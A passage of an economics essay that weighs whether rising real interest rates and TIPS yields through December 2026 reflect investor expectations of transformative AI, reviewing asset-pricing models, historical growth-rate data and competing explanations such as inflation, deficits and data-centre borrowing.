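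In Chen's model, a "singularity" raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical investor's share, so that investor's consumption falls by 25%. Much of the gain goes to founders and other owners of private AI companies. The investor can't buy stakes in those companies and so buys listed AI stocks as partial insurance. If the annual chance of a singularity is 1%, AI stocks trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other stocks at 13.3 times.

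Chen doesn't report a safe interest rate, but the same Euler equation implies one:

1/(1 + r) = 0.96 × 1.02^(−4) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − ξ) × 0.75^(−4)]

Here p is the annual chance of a singularity and ξ is the chance that it causes extinction. The factor 0.96 represents impatience, 1.02 represents ordinary growth, and the exponent 4 corresponds to η. Since 0.75^(−4) is about 3.2, an extra dollar is worth more than three times as much to the investor after a singularity. The table shows the equation's results for several scenarios, with p = 1% in all but the first. The tenfold boom and the tax also come from Chen's paper.

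| Scenario | Investor's consumption in a singularity | One-year safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| No singularity | – | 12.8% |
| Output up 50%, investor's share halves | −25% | 10.4% |
| Output up 50%, investor's share unchanged | +50% | 13.7% |
| Output up tenfold, investor keeps 5% of the old share | −50% | −2.0% |
| Tenfold output, with a 30% tax on AI owners for investors' benefit | +250% | 13.9% |
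| Extinction | – | 13.9% |

The levels are far too high, a familiar problem in models with an η of 4, so only the differences are informative. A 1% risk of displacement lowers the safe rate by 2.4 points, while the same boom with an unchanged share raises it by 0.9 points. Extinction risk also raises the rate, but if investors lose 25%, more than two thirds of singularities would have to end in extinction for this effect to outweigh displacement. The tax has the largest effect. Even though Chen assumes that over a quarter of the revenue is wasted, the tax leaves investors 3.5 times as rich as before and turns the fall in the interest rate into a rise.

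### Owners who save more as they get richer

In the basic model, people save in order to spend later. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, adds a second motive. Workers spend all of their wages, while capitalists own everything and value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys. The real rate is then

r = ρ + g − θc

where c is the capitalists' consumption, g is its growth and θ is the strength of their wish to be wealthy. The growth term is the same as in the Euler equation with η = 1. What's new is the last term, which means that capitalists accept a lower return as they get richer.

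AI does tasks that workers used to do, so the income from those tasks goes to the owners of AI capital, which makes them richer. Once there is enough AI capital, the economy can stay permanently at a higher level of capital and a lower interest rate. Wages are also higher, because workers have more conventional capital to work with, although their share of income is lower.

Investors who price everything correctly would never invest enough to leave the old state, so in Caballero's model the economy reaches the new one only through a period of excessive optimism. Share prices rise, firms invest heavily, and their demand for funds pushes up the interest rate. If investors become disillusioned too early, the economy returns to the old state. If they become disillusioned later, share prices still fall, but the new capital remains and the interest rate settles below its original level.

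The parameters in Caballero's example imply only a small fall in the real rate, from about 3.0% before the boom to 2.6% after it. Caballero chose them to draw figures, not to match data. The model also does not easily explain falling yields on bonds that mature in a few years, because rates are high during the boom. The lower rate applies only to the later years of a long bond.

The premise about saving has decent support. In Harvard Magazine's *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, Ludwig Straub and colleagues find that the top 10% of American earners save 10 to 20 percentage points more of their income than other Americans of similar age. The evidence on the boom is less favourable. In Caballero's model, capitalists consume less to pay for the investment, but the Minneapolis Fed thinks AI has been raising American consumption by raising share prices. The S&P 500 rose 80% between the release of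 ChatGPT and late July 2026, and people spend about 3 cents of each extra dollar of stock wealth.

A similar shift in income could lower rates sooner by weakening demand. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) points out that workers spend a large part of what they earn. If automation moves income away from them, total spending may fall and cause a slump, which a central bank would fight with looser policy. That would lower short-term rates while the slump lasted, but it has little bearing on a 30-year yield.

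### Faster growth makes government debt safer

The models above treat a government bond's payment as certain. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron examine where the money for that payment comes from. A government services its debt out of primary surpluses, which are its tax revenue minus all spending except interest. Faster growth raises revenue much more than spending. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower for ten years, revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Spending changes less because Medicare and Medicaid depend mostly on the number of old people, and Social Security adjusts existing pensions for prices instead of wages.

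To value this effect, they add extra growth to the budget office's 30-year projection. They also let the real interest rate rise roughly one for one with growth, as in the basic argument.

| Extra productivity growth | Gain in the value of US debt | Gain if interest rates did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points a year | $1.3 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| 0.5 points a year | $6.5 trillion | $13.3 trillion |

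With an extra half a percentage point of growth, the debt levels off near 124% of GDP instead of reaching 172% by 2055. Higher interest rates cancel about half of the gain, but bondholders still benefit overall. In the model, growth still raises real rates, but it also has an opposing effect that applies only to government bonds, not to private loans, even those with no risk of default.

The implied fall in yields is less certain than the table suggests. A gain of $1.3 trillion is about 4% of the debt's market value of $32.1 trillion. Lustig, Kung and Paron convert this into a fall in nominal yields of about 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another. The 70-point figure fits if a fall of one percentage point in yields raises the debt's value by about 6%, and the 101-point figure fits if the rise is 4%. Of the 101 basis points, 39 are lower expected inflation, which wouldn't affect TIPS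 yields. Another 44 are a lower term premium, and 17 reflect what investors will pay for the convenience of holding Treasuries. By the same conversion, an extra half percentage point of growth would lower nominal yields by 3.5 to 5 percentage points. That is most or all of the yield on Treasury bonds in recent years, so the estimate can hold only for small changes.

The valuation itself also has a weakness, because it assumes that some unspecified correction to the budget will take place. The projected surpluses over the next 30 years are worth minus $12.5 trillion, so the entire value of the debt depends on surpluses after 2055. The three economists choose those later surpluses so that the total matches today's market price, which is a reasonable way to study changes in value.

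The gain also disappears if the government gives it away. Tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the late-1990s surpluses within a couple of years, and the three economists think the same could happen again. AI itself might also reduce the gain. The Brookings working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US* lists longer lives, support for displaced workers, lower taxes on capital than on wages, higher interest costs and an AI arms race as possible offsets. Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune* that economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve think such disruption could cancel more than half of a $2.2 trillion saving by 2036. The Budget Lab at Yale is somewhat more hopeful in Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). It expects debt to level off relative to the economy if growth is strong and mass unemployment doesn't follow. If mass unemployment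 does follow, AI still improves the fiscal outlook, but by less. Andrews and Farboodi tested the effect more directly by looking at the price of insurance against a US default, and found no strong pattern around AI releases.

### New goods, habits and short-sighted consumers

The basic argument also assumes that an extra dollar becomes less valuable as people get richer. Nicholas Decker disputes this in a passage that Marginal Revolution quoted in January 2025. Economic growth can mean more of the same goods or better ones, and he gives the example of television, which has become both cheaper and much better. If AI improves what money can buy, a dollar may be worth more in the future, and people should save more now.

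Whether Decker's argument works depends partly on how statisticians measure prices. Suppose televisions and everything else become twice as good at the same price. If the price index fully accounts for the improvement, measured prices halve and real consumption doubles. With η = 1, the real rate then has to rise just as it would if people had twice as many goods. If the index misses the improvement, measured prices stay the same. A dollar paid out by a TIPS then buys twice the quality, but with η = 1 each unit of quality is worth half as much, so the yield doesn't change. Measured growth doesn't change either. For people to want to save more, as Decker suggests, η has to be below 1 or the new goods have to be more than better versions of existing ones. For example, a million-dollar treatment that added decades of healthy life would give even rich people a good reason to want more money.

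The exceptions that Chow and colleagues now allow include new goods and a concern only for relative position, but the exact form of that concern matters. If people care about the ratio of their consumption to everyone else's, an extra dollar buys less status as others get richer, and the real rate is ρ + g whatever η is. Growth drops out of the real rate only if people care about the gap in dollars. Habits work similarly. Someone whose habits always keep pace with 30% growth never feels any richer, but an extra dollar is still a shrinking share of what she is used to, so growth still raises the real rate.

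Consumers may also not look ahead. Maresca notes that many households pay little attention to AI and expect the economy to carry on as it is, and the Minneapolis Fed sees no sign that they are preparing for either a richer or a poorer future. This seriously weakens the extinction half of the argument, because people who don't anticipate extinction have no reason to save less. The growth half is less affected, because firms will still compete for funds when AI arrives, and bond traders who foresee this will demand higher long-term yields now, even if nobody else foresees it.

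### Moderate gains and 30% growth

Many of these objections are strongest when growth is only somewhat faster than usual. The table shows what happens to them as growth increases, excluding the race model because it raises rates.

| Mechanism | Moderate AI gains | Growth of 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Bond buyers lose out (Maresca's 2026 paper, Chen) | Safe rates can fall | Safe rates can fall, but only if bond buyers risk ruin |
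| Rich owners save more (Caballero) | Higher during the boom, slightly lower afterwards | Much higher, at least for years |
| Government debt becomes safer (Lustig, Kung and Paron) | Treasury yields can fall | Offset far too small |
| New or better goods | Rates can stay flat | Rates stay flat only if new goods keep up with incomes or the price index misses them |

The fiscal mechanism reaches its limit first, because it can't lower rates much further once investors consider Treasuries almost perfectly safe. Growth of 30%, by contrast, would raise rates by about 28 percentage points with η = 1.

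In Caballero's example, the desire for wealth lowers the rate by about 4.4 percentage points once the new capital is in place. Consumption growth of 30% a year would at first raise the rate by much more than that. If applied literally, the formula implies that the wealth effect would match the growth effect after six or seven years, because the wealth effect grows with consumption. But the model's economy has stopped growing by then, and Caballero doesn't apply the formula to continuing explosive growth.

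Displacement is the one objection that can still hold if growth reaches 30%. If growth jumps to 11% in year 10, average consumption in year 30 is about six times what it would be without AI. Bond buyers would then be poorer than without AI only if they lost more than five sixths of their share of the economy. With 30% growth, average consumption is about 270 times as high, and they would have to lose more than 99.6% of their share. But even a small chance of such a loss can keep bonds valuable. With η = 1, a 1% chance that AI leaves a bond buyer with a hundredth of what she would have consumed without it is enough to make the bond as valuable to her as if AI never came, even if she is 270 times richer in every other case.

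The basic argument therefore holds only if investors are confident that AI will not ruin them while the government is still paying its debts. At 30% growth, governments could prevent such ruin cheaply. By year 30, a transfer of less than 0.4% of output, shared equally, would give everyone the average consumption of a world without AI. Investors who expect governments to transfer at least that much should still demand high interest rates.

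## Historical and cross-country data: do real rates follow expected growth and mortality?

The models differ on AI, but nearly all imply that real rates rise when people expect faster ordinary growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found this pattern in recent bond data. Several economists who studied longer periods found a weak or negative link. Human extinction has no precedent, so the evidence on the effect of extinction risk comes mostly from people whose own life expectancy changed.

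### Growth forecasts and real rates since the 1990s

In the November 2023 version of their paper, Chow and colleagues measured ten-year real rates in two ways. First, they used yields on inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Brazil. Second, for a sample of 89 countries, they took ordinary ten-year bond yields and subtracted the inflation that professional forecasters expected over the same ten years. The forecasts came from the survey firm Consensus Economics, which also asks about GDP and consumption growth. They subtracted an estimate of default risk from both measures, because some of these governments might not repay.

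The table shows how many percentage points the real rate rises for each extra percentage point of expected growth, which is η in the Euler equation. Standard errors are in parentheses, and doubling one gives a rough margin of error.

| | Inflation-linked bonds, GDP growth | Inflation-linked bonds, consumption growth | Nominal yield minus forecast inflation, GDP growth | Nominal yield minus forecast inflation, consumption growth |
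|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 (0.08) | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.19 (0.04) | 0.19 (0.04) |
| Change between surveys | 0.99 (0.26) | 0.50 (0.22) | 0.42 (0.12) | 0.23 (0.09) |
| Change over two years | 0.41 (0.15) | 0.44 (0.15) | 0.33 (0.16) | 0.28 (0.15) |
| Change over five years | 0.40 (0.18) | 0.63 (0.14) | 0.89 (0.22) | 0.82 (0.21) |

All sixteen estimates are positive, and all but one are significant at the 5% level. The twelve estimates based on changes average 0.53. Chow and colleagues trust these more than the estimates based on levels because they can't measure the level of default risk precisely.

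Chow and colleagues' adjustment for default risk looks too large. They assume that investors recover 60% of their money when a government defaults. If insurance against default costs 2% of the debt a year, this implies a default probability of 4 to 5% a year, which they subtract from the yield. But an investor who would lose only 40% in a default needs about 2 percentage points of extra yield to cover the risk. The method therefore subtracts too much and makes real rates in risky countries look too low. Many of these are emerging economies with high expected growth, which may be one reason why the larger sample gives only 0.19 in levels. Chow and colleagues report that subtracting the insurance cost instead still gives significant results in the same direction.

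The standard errors probably understate the uncertainty. They allow for persistence over time, but bond yields also move together across countries, so 89 countries amount to far fewer than 89 separate tests. The regressions also don't remove worldwide swings. If growth forecasts fell everywhere after 2008 while central banks were cutting rates and buying bonds, that counts as support for the theory. In the regressions on changes, expected growth explains at most 10% of the variation in real rates.

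The effect of AI may also be larger than 0.53, because a small country that expects a boom can borrow abroad, so its real rate rises by less than it would if the whole world expected the same boom. Transformative AI would presumably cause a worldwide boom, with nobody outside it to borrow from.

Using data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, Chow and colleagues also find that higher real rates preceded faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. By their half-serious calculation, the American ten-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 predicts average growth of 2.6% over the following decade, and the British rate of −0.2% predicts 0.7%. That is about one extra percentage point of growth for each extra point on the real rate. But these comparisons rest on very little independent data. American inflation-linked yields start in 1999, so by 2022 only four year-end yields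 had 20 years of growth after them, and those four periods had 17 years in common.

None of this shows that growth expectations cause high real rates. Chow and colleagues planned to test causation with announcements of new patents, which should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to the bond market, but that part of the 2023 paper was still marked "in progress". They nevertheless claimed causation in its abstract and again in the December 2024 abstract, which a finance blog reposted as *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025). Andrews and Farboodi describe the 2026 version more modestly, as finding that medium-term real rates are positively correlated with both expected and realised growth.

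### Why longer histories give a different answer

Hamilton, Harris and colleagues (2015), in *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate*, used data from many countries going back to the 19th century and called the link between the equilibrium real rate and trend growth "much more tenuous than widely believed". Econbrowser's *What is the new normal for the real interest rate?* (2015) gives their example from the United States, where average growth and the average real rate were negatively correlated across the last seven economic expansions.

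Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2022) studied several centuries of data. According to Klement, in *another look at the long term trend*, they did not find the long-term link that textbooks predict, and higher growth tended to coincide with lower real rates. Andrews and Farboodi list three more studies with modest or negative results, by Hansen and Seshadri (2013), Borio and colleagues (2017) and Lunsford and West (2019), and note that this earlier work uses shorter-term rates, other measures of expected inflation, or both.

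Using short-term rates could explain much of this, because high rates slow growth over a year or two. Hamilton and colleagues study the federal funds rate, an overnight rate, so the problem applies to them. Averaging over a whole expansion removes some of this effect, but the Federal Reserve spent much of the 1980s lowering inflation and keeping it low. With only seven expansions, one such decade can determine the sign of the correlation.

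The measure of inflation matters too, because many studies estimate expected inflation by extrapolating from past inflation. Chow and colleagues give the example of September 2023, when American inflation had been 3.7% over the previous year but professional forecasters expected 2.7% over the next. A researcher who assumed that investors expected 3.7% would put the real rate one percentage point too low. With a coefficient of 0.53, that error is about as large as the effect of a two-point change in expected growth. The example is somewhat unfair, since most statistical models would predict at least a partial return to normal inflation. Some series also change method partway through. Rachel (2025), for example, subtracts actual inflation before 1991 and IMF inflation forecasts from 1991 onwards.

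Random errors of this kind weaken a correlation but don't turn it negative. Errors can do that only if they are related to growth, and wars are a likely source of such errors. Hamilton and colleagues found very negative real rates during the world wars, when prices surged. In the United States, wartime production also made GDP grow extremely fast.

Rogoff and colleagues use long-term rates, so their results need another explanation. Chow and colleagues suspect default risk. In Schmelzing's historical data, real rates rise sharply during the Napoleonic Wars, probably because lenders feared that governments wouldn't repay. If governments gradually became more likely to repay, measured real rates would have fallen over the centuries in which growth picked up, even if the risk-free rate rose with growth. Chow and colleagues also mention that people may have become more patient. Both explanations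 are plausible but hard to check, because we can't observe default risk or patience in the 17th century.

Real rates kept drifting down through the Industrial Revolution, the closest precedent for transformative AI. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because growth in income per person rose by just one or two percentage points over several generations. With a coefficient of 0.53 on growth, real rates should have risen by about one point at most, which falling default risk could easily have hidden.

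A more serious worry is that monetary policy may also affect long-term rates. *Leaning Against Inflation Experiences* attributes much of the slow movement in real rates to monetary policy. In this account, people expect the inflation they have lived through, and a central bank has to keep policy tight or loose for many years to bring those expectations back to its target. If so, real rates could have fallen since the 1980s because memories of high inflation were fading, and growth forecasts could have fallen over the same years for other reasons.

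The timing of the fall is at least compatible with this. Christensen and Rudebusch looked at three-day windows around Federal Reserve meetings between July 1997 and December 2019. In those windows, the ten-year TIPS yield fell by an average of 0.67 basis points a day, which adds up to about 3.7 percentage points. On all other days it showed no significant trend. Either the Fed was moving long-term real rates, or investors were learning about the economy's long-run prospects from its announcements. The fall in yields is evidence for a growth effect only if the second explanation is right.

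Growth may also be only one of several influences of similar size. Rachel and Smith thought that global growth might slow by up to one percentage point, and that expectations of this could account for about 100 basis points of the fall in real rates. They attributed another 90 basis points to the effect of demographic change on saving, and considered shifts in saving and investment more important overall than growth. If they are right, a simple correlation between growth and real rates can be weak or negative even though growth affects them.

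The published results don't show how much of the disagreement comes from method, because the studies also cover different countries and centuries. A better test would run the same regression on the same countries and years, first with short rates and then with backward-looking inflation, to see whether the positive coefficient disappears. For now, the recent data deserve more weight on how investors in modern government bonds respond to growth forecasts. Even so, the older data are a good reason not to assume that the estimate of 0.53 holds in all countries and periods.

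### Do people who expect to die sooner save less?

Chow and colleagues review several studies of how individuals respond to changes in their own life expectancy, and two of the best are from Malawi. Baranov and Kohler (2018) compared places that got a new AIDS treatment earlier with places that got it later. Where the treatment raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. In an experiment, Ciancio and colleagues (2020) gave more accurate information to people who were too pessimistic about their life expectancy. Those people then invested more in farming and livestock.

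Two other studies give the size of the effect, though for education and not for saving:

- Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) studied people with the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to around 60. Those who learned early that they carried it were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.
- Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009) studied Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953, when deaths in childbirth fell suddenly. Each additional year of life expectancy increased years of education by 3%.

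For comparison, a constant 1% annual chance of extinction would reduce the life expectancy of someone who would otherwise live another 60 years to about 45 more years. The Huntington's gene causes a loss of similar size, so if people believed in such a risk and behaved like the people in these studies, they would change their plans substantially.

But education is an imperfect stand-in for buying bonds, because a degree is worth nothing to anyone once its owner dies, whereas bonds can go to her children. The study closest to ordinary saving is Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019), which found in American survey data that people who are pessimistic about their survival save less, even after controlling for risk preferences, cognitive ability and socioeconomic factors. But this is only a correlation. People in poor health may expect to die early and also have medical bills that leave them little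 to save.

Nuclear war is a closer parallel to extinction because it threatens everyone at once. Slemrod (1990) compared 19 rich countries in the 1980s and found that national saving rates tended to be lower where more people feared nuclear war. This is weak evidence, because the sample is small and the countries also differed in their pensions, taxes and much else. Other researchers compared the American private saving rate over the Cold War with opinion polls and with the Doomsday Clock, and one study used a 1990 survey of 431 Americans. Chow and colleagues cite this American work in support of their argument, but they describe it as finding that greater fear went with higher saving, whereas their argument predicts lower saving. This may be a slip, but their description doesn't justify counting the American results as support for the theory.

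Even a clear result would be hard to apply to AI, since many people might survive a nuclear war and would badly need their savings. The Cuban Missile Crisis also provides little evidence of how investors would price a catastrophe, because they don't seem to have expected one. Burdekin and Siklos (2022) collected daily share prices from Canada and Mexico, added American data, and concluded that investors saw very little chance of nuclear weapons being used.

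The step from individual saving to interest rates is the least tested part of the argument. Chow and colleagues concede that the studies of individuals support only the mechanism. The nearest thing to economy-wide evidence comes from the reverse case, in which people live longer. Christensen and Rudebusch report that, in Rachel's model, longer retirements are among the changes that have lowered the natural rate since 1990. That fits the theory, but people who expect a long retirement save to cover years without wages, which is a different motive from simply expecting to be alive.

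### Extrapolating to 30% growth

The growth data cover differences of a few percentage points, but the argument is about a jump of roughly 28. Chow and colleagues' main regressions even exclude cases where expected GDP growth changed by more than half a point between consecutive surveys, to avoid noisy observations from volatile times. Taken at face value, the average coefficient of 0.53 implies that 30% growth would raise real rates by about 15 percentage points. The lowest of the twelve estimates based on changes implies about 6 points and the highest about 28. All of these increases would be very large by historical standards.

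These figures assume that the relationship holds far outside the range of the data, where the regressions can't be used to answer the objections to the basic argument. Growth of 2 or 3% a year seldom ruins the people who buy government bonds, so past data contain almost no information about how they would behave if they feared that AI might ruin them. Past data also contain almost no information about the effect of new goods that keep money valuable to people who are already very rich.

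Smaller accelerations in growth require only modest extrapolation, but they also produce a weaker signal. If expected growth rose from between 2 and 3% to 5%, the average coefficient implies that real rates would rise by only 1 to 1.6 percentage points. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin estimates that long-term rates have risen by 3 to 4 points since the depths of the pandemic, and thinks the cause is probably monetary policy.

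## The level of yields from 2023 to December 2026

American real yields were already high by recent standards when Halperin gave that estimate in March 2026, and they have risen a good deal since. The table shows ten-year and 30-year yields on TIPS. Most of the figures are monthly averages from FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (*Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* and *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*). The ten-year figure for May 2026 comes from the bank's archive, ALFRED (*Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*). The ten-year figures for December 2025 and December 2026 are for single days and come from EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

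| Date | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 1.29% | 1.42% |
| May 2023 | 1.36% | 1.60% |
| October 2023 | 2.41% | 2.48% |
| September 2024 | 1.62% | 1.93% |
| December 2024 | 2.09% | 2.31% |
| December 2025 | 1.85% | 2.58% |
| May 2026 | 2.04% | 2.73% |
| August 2026 | 2.40% | about 3.0% |
| October 2026 | 2.78% | – |
| 2 December 2026 | 2.91% | – |

The latest ten-year yield is higher than any monthly average between 2003 and 2024. The highest of those averages was 2.89% in November 2008, when the financial crisis had made TIPS hard to sell. Yields have since edged up further, to 2.95% (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*).

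In August, the ten-year real yield was about 2.4% and the 30-year real yield about 3.0%, according to a Federal Reserve table of daily rates. The gap had narrowed from 0.7 percentage points in May to a little under 0.6. If it has kept narrowing, the 30-year real yield is now around 3.3 or 3.4%.

A 30-year loan amounts to a ten-year loan followed by a 20-year loan, so the ten-year and 30-year yields together imply an interest rate for the later 20 years, called a forward rate. This rate rose from about 1.7% in May 2023 to about 3.1% in May 2026, roughly twice as much as the ten-year yield did. Up to May 2026, then, the rise was mostly in rates for the late 2030s and beyond. The ten-year yield then rose by almost 0.9 percentage points in a little over six months.

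Very short AI timelines should have pushed ten-year yields above 30-year yields, but the table shows no date when the ten-year yield was higher.

### How much belief in AI the rise allows

In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin said a 30-year real yield of 2.75% was far below what investors would demand if they shared the expectations about AI common in San Francisco. He thought a boom like that of the late 1990s was quite plausible, with AI companies growing very fast but the whole economy growing at nowhere near 30%. He also pointed out that people in San Francisco are betting tens of billions of dollars, and their own careers, on the opposite view.

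The bound from the theory section, −ln(1 − p)/h, gives a way to check this. Turned around, it gives the lowest probability of AI within h years that could explain a given rise in an h-year yield. The 30-year yield rose by 1.15 points between May 2023 and the day of Halperin's interview. If AI caused all of that, then

p ≥ 1 − e^(−30 × 0.0115) ≈ 29%

The minimum is 16% if AI caused half of the rise and 8% if it caused a quarter. If AI caused none of it, the rise implies nothing about timelines. With a 30-year yield of 3.3% or 3.4%, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 40%.

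That is a much larger number than Halperin's reading might suggest, and it depends on several simplifications:

- The formula is for a zero-coupon bond, and TIPS pay interest along the way. A rise in yields from 1.60% to 2.75% cuts the price of a 30-year zero-coupon bond by 29%, but it cuts the price of a bond with a 1.60% coupon by only 23%. The minimum probability falls to 23% as well.
- The 2.75% is a figure for one day. The average for March 2026 was 2.62%, which gives a minimum of 26%.
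- The calculation assumes that the yield without AI would have stayed at 1.60% for three years.

The third assumption matters by far the most, because nobody can observe what the yield would have been without AI. The table shows how the answer changes with other plausible choices, again for a yield of 2.75% and assuming AI explains the whole difference.

| Assumed 30-year yield without AI | Rise to explain | Minimum chance of AI within 30 years |
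|---|---|---|
| −0.44% (November 2021, the lowest month since 2010) | 3.19 points | 62% |
| 1.06% (average from 2010 to 2019) | 1.69 points | 40% |
| 1.60% (May 2023) | 1.15 points | 29% |
| 2.16% (February 2010, the first month of the series) | 0.59 points | 16% |
| 2.8% (the rate without AI in Chow and colleagues' calibration) | none | 0% |

The March yield can be read as implying a 40% chance of transformative AI if yields in the 2010s were normal, but the standard model, taken at face value, implies that yields have only just returned to where they should have been all along. The level of yields can't show which reading is right.

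The level of yields does support Halperin on short timelines. In the worked example, an even chance of AI in year 5 added 4.7 points to the ten-year yield. The ten-year yield has risen by about 1.6 points since May 2023, and part of that surely has nothing to do with AI. Investors who expected to be vastly richer or dead by the early 2030s wouldn't lend at under 3%, unless they also expected bonds to be valuable in some AI scenarios, as in the models where bond buyers lose out.

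The evidence is much weaker for his suggestion that markets may not expect explosive growth even within 20 years. A 50% chance of AI in year 20 would add only about 2.1 percentage points to the 30-year yield, and the yield has probably already risen 1.7 or 1.8 points since May 2023, so the cause of that rise matters a great deal.

### Most of the rise came before ChatGPT

The 30-year real yield rose from −0.44% in November 2021 to an average of 1.60% in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Almost two thirds of the rise between November 2021 and May 2026 therefore happened before most investors had any reason to think about AI. The ten-year real yield rose even more over the same year, by about 2.6 percentage points.

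Halperin's explanation, that the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation, fits this period well but the next few years less well. The 30-year yield was the same in May 2023 as in November 2022, and the further rise to 2.73% by May 2026 came mostly from the forward rate for the years after the mid-2030s. A central bank that raises rates to bring inflation down normally lowers them again once it has succeeded, so its decisions should have little effect on rates that far ahead.

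Four explanations remain for the later rise: an inflation shock and the expected response to it, government deficits, borrowing for data centres, and faster expected growth. More than one could be true, and the original argument is only about the last.

### Inflation and the Federal Reserve in 2026

The inflation shock is the clearest explanation for the rise in yields in 2026. *Progress and peril* (2026), a chapter of the Bank for International Settlements' annual report, describes how the war in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz from early March. The closure cut crude oil supply by about 13%, compared with around 8% in the crises of the 1970s, and oil briefly reached $120 a barrel. Global inflation rose by half a percentage point. CBS News' *Why the bond market is freaking out* reports that investors worried the Fed would have to raise interest rates. By 4 December, futures prices implied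 that a rise that month was almost certain.

*Is It Real?* (Chinn 2026) found that most of the rise in ten-year Treasury yields from the end of February to late September was in real yields. Over the full year to December, the ordinary ten-year yield rose by 0.96 points and the real yield, measured by TIPS, rose by 1.06, so compensation for inflation fell slightly. If investors had only expected more inflation, ordinary yields would have risen but TIPS yields wouldn't have. Investors seem to trust the Fed to control inflation and to expect high real rates while it does so.

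But monetary policy can explain only part of the rise in the ten-year yield. The two-year Treasury yield rose by 1.34 points over the year. If investors expected real short-term rates to be higher by that amount for two years and then return to their old path, the ten-year yield would have risen by about 0.27 points. For monetary policy to explain the whole 1.06 points, investors would have to expect real short-term rates to be about a point higher for an entire decade, which is a long time for a central bank to be responding to one oil shock.

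The 30-year yield also shows that rates for the more distant future were still rising. Between May and August the ten-year yield rose by 0.36 points. If investors had changed their minds only about the next ten years, that would have added 0.12 points to the 30-year yield, but it rose by about 0.25. By the end of September the ordinary 30-year yield had passed 5.61%, its highest level since 2002, according to The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026). The newspaper attributed the rise to inflation worries and a large supply of new corporate bonds.

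### Deficits or data centres

Robin Brooks, an economist who writes about bond markets, thinks the cause is government debt. He thinks investors want extra yield, called a fiscal risk premium, because they doubt that the US will bring its deficits under control. The rival view is that the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres, are borrowing so much that everyone else has to pay more for credit.

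The BIS expects the five biggest hyperscalers to spend more than $1 trillion on AI equipment and buildings in 2025 and 2026 combined. Their spending is growing faster than their earnings, so some have begun to issue debt, and AI-related firms have sold record volumes of bonds. By some estimates, AI investment added about one percentage point to US growth in 2025. Halperin also thinks this demand for capital is probably already raising rates.

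Brooks has two arguments against it. The first is that companies as a whole are nowhere near as short of savings, relative to what they invest, as they were in the technology boom around 2000, whereas government borrowing is large by historical standards. This is a reasonable point about who is using up the savings, but it doesn't show that AI has had little effect. If a company used to buy Treasury bonds with its spare profits and now spends those profits on data centres, everyone else has less savings to borrow, even though the company hasn't borrowed anything. AI's effect depends on how much lower corporate investment would be without it.

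The second argument is based on a sharp fall in AI shares in early November 2026. They fell after the midterm elections, partly because investors feared tighter rules on building data centres. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) treats that week as a natural experiment. If AI investment had been driving up long-term yields, they should have fallen when its prospects got worse. Two-year and ten-year yields did fall, but the rate for a ten-year loan starting in ten years' time did not, and Brooks concludes that deficits caused the rise in long-term yields.

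That conclusion seems too quick. A data-centre boom should raise rates mainly during construction, in the next few years, and the yields covering those years are the ones that fell. The result is better evidence against the idea that investors expect AI to transform the economy in the late 2030s and 2040s, since that belief should show up in the more distant rate.

Even in that week, two effects could have cancelled out. If faster growth makes government debt safer, as Lustig, Kung and Paron argue, bad news about AI lowers yields by reducing expected growth and raises them by making the deficit look worse. Long-term yields could then stay flat even if investors changed their minds a lot. It was also election week, and a change in control of Congress affects expected deficits directly, so we can't separate the explanations using that week alone.

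Brooks also cites the government's jobs report from the Friday of that week, which showed 165,000 new jobs when forecasters had expected 70,000. The two-year yield rose by five basis points. Brooks argues that if AI were a big part of US growth, the yield should have risen by less than it usually does after a surprise of that size, and takes the actual rise as a sign that growth doesn't depend critically on AI. The rise is only loosely connected to AI's role in growth, because the two-year yield mostly reflects expectations of what the Fed will do next, and the Fed was already worried about inflation.

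It would be useful to know which side is right, but we would learn less about AI timelines than one might hope. The minimum probability calculated above is zero whether deficits or data-centre borrowing caused the rise. The bound covers only the part of a rise that comes from investors expecting to be much richer or dead, and investors can lend to a hyperscaler without expecting either.

Some of the rise could also come from investors expecting faster growth but not transformative AI. Most estimates reported by the BIS put AI's effect on productivity growth at less than one percentage point a year. The average coefficient in Chow and colleagues' regressions is 0.53, which implies that an extra point of expected growth would add about half a point to real yields, a sizeable share of the 1.15-point rise up to March 2026.

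### A test using the dates of the news

The most careful attempt to separate these causes is the August 2026 paper by Christensen and Rudebusch. They study r*, the natural rate, rather than trying to explain TIPS yields directly. They measure r* as the average real short-term rate that investors expect over a five-year period starting five years ahead. They estimate it from bond prices by removing the estimated term premium and, in two of their four models, a premium for TIPS being hard to sell. Depending on the model, r* rose by between 96 and 147 basis points from its low in 2020 or 2021 to the end of September 2025. Surveys of forecasters and Fed policymakers also show a rise, so it isn't just a product of the models.

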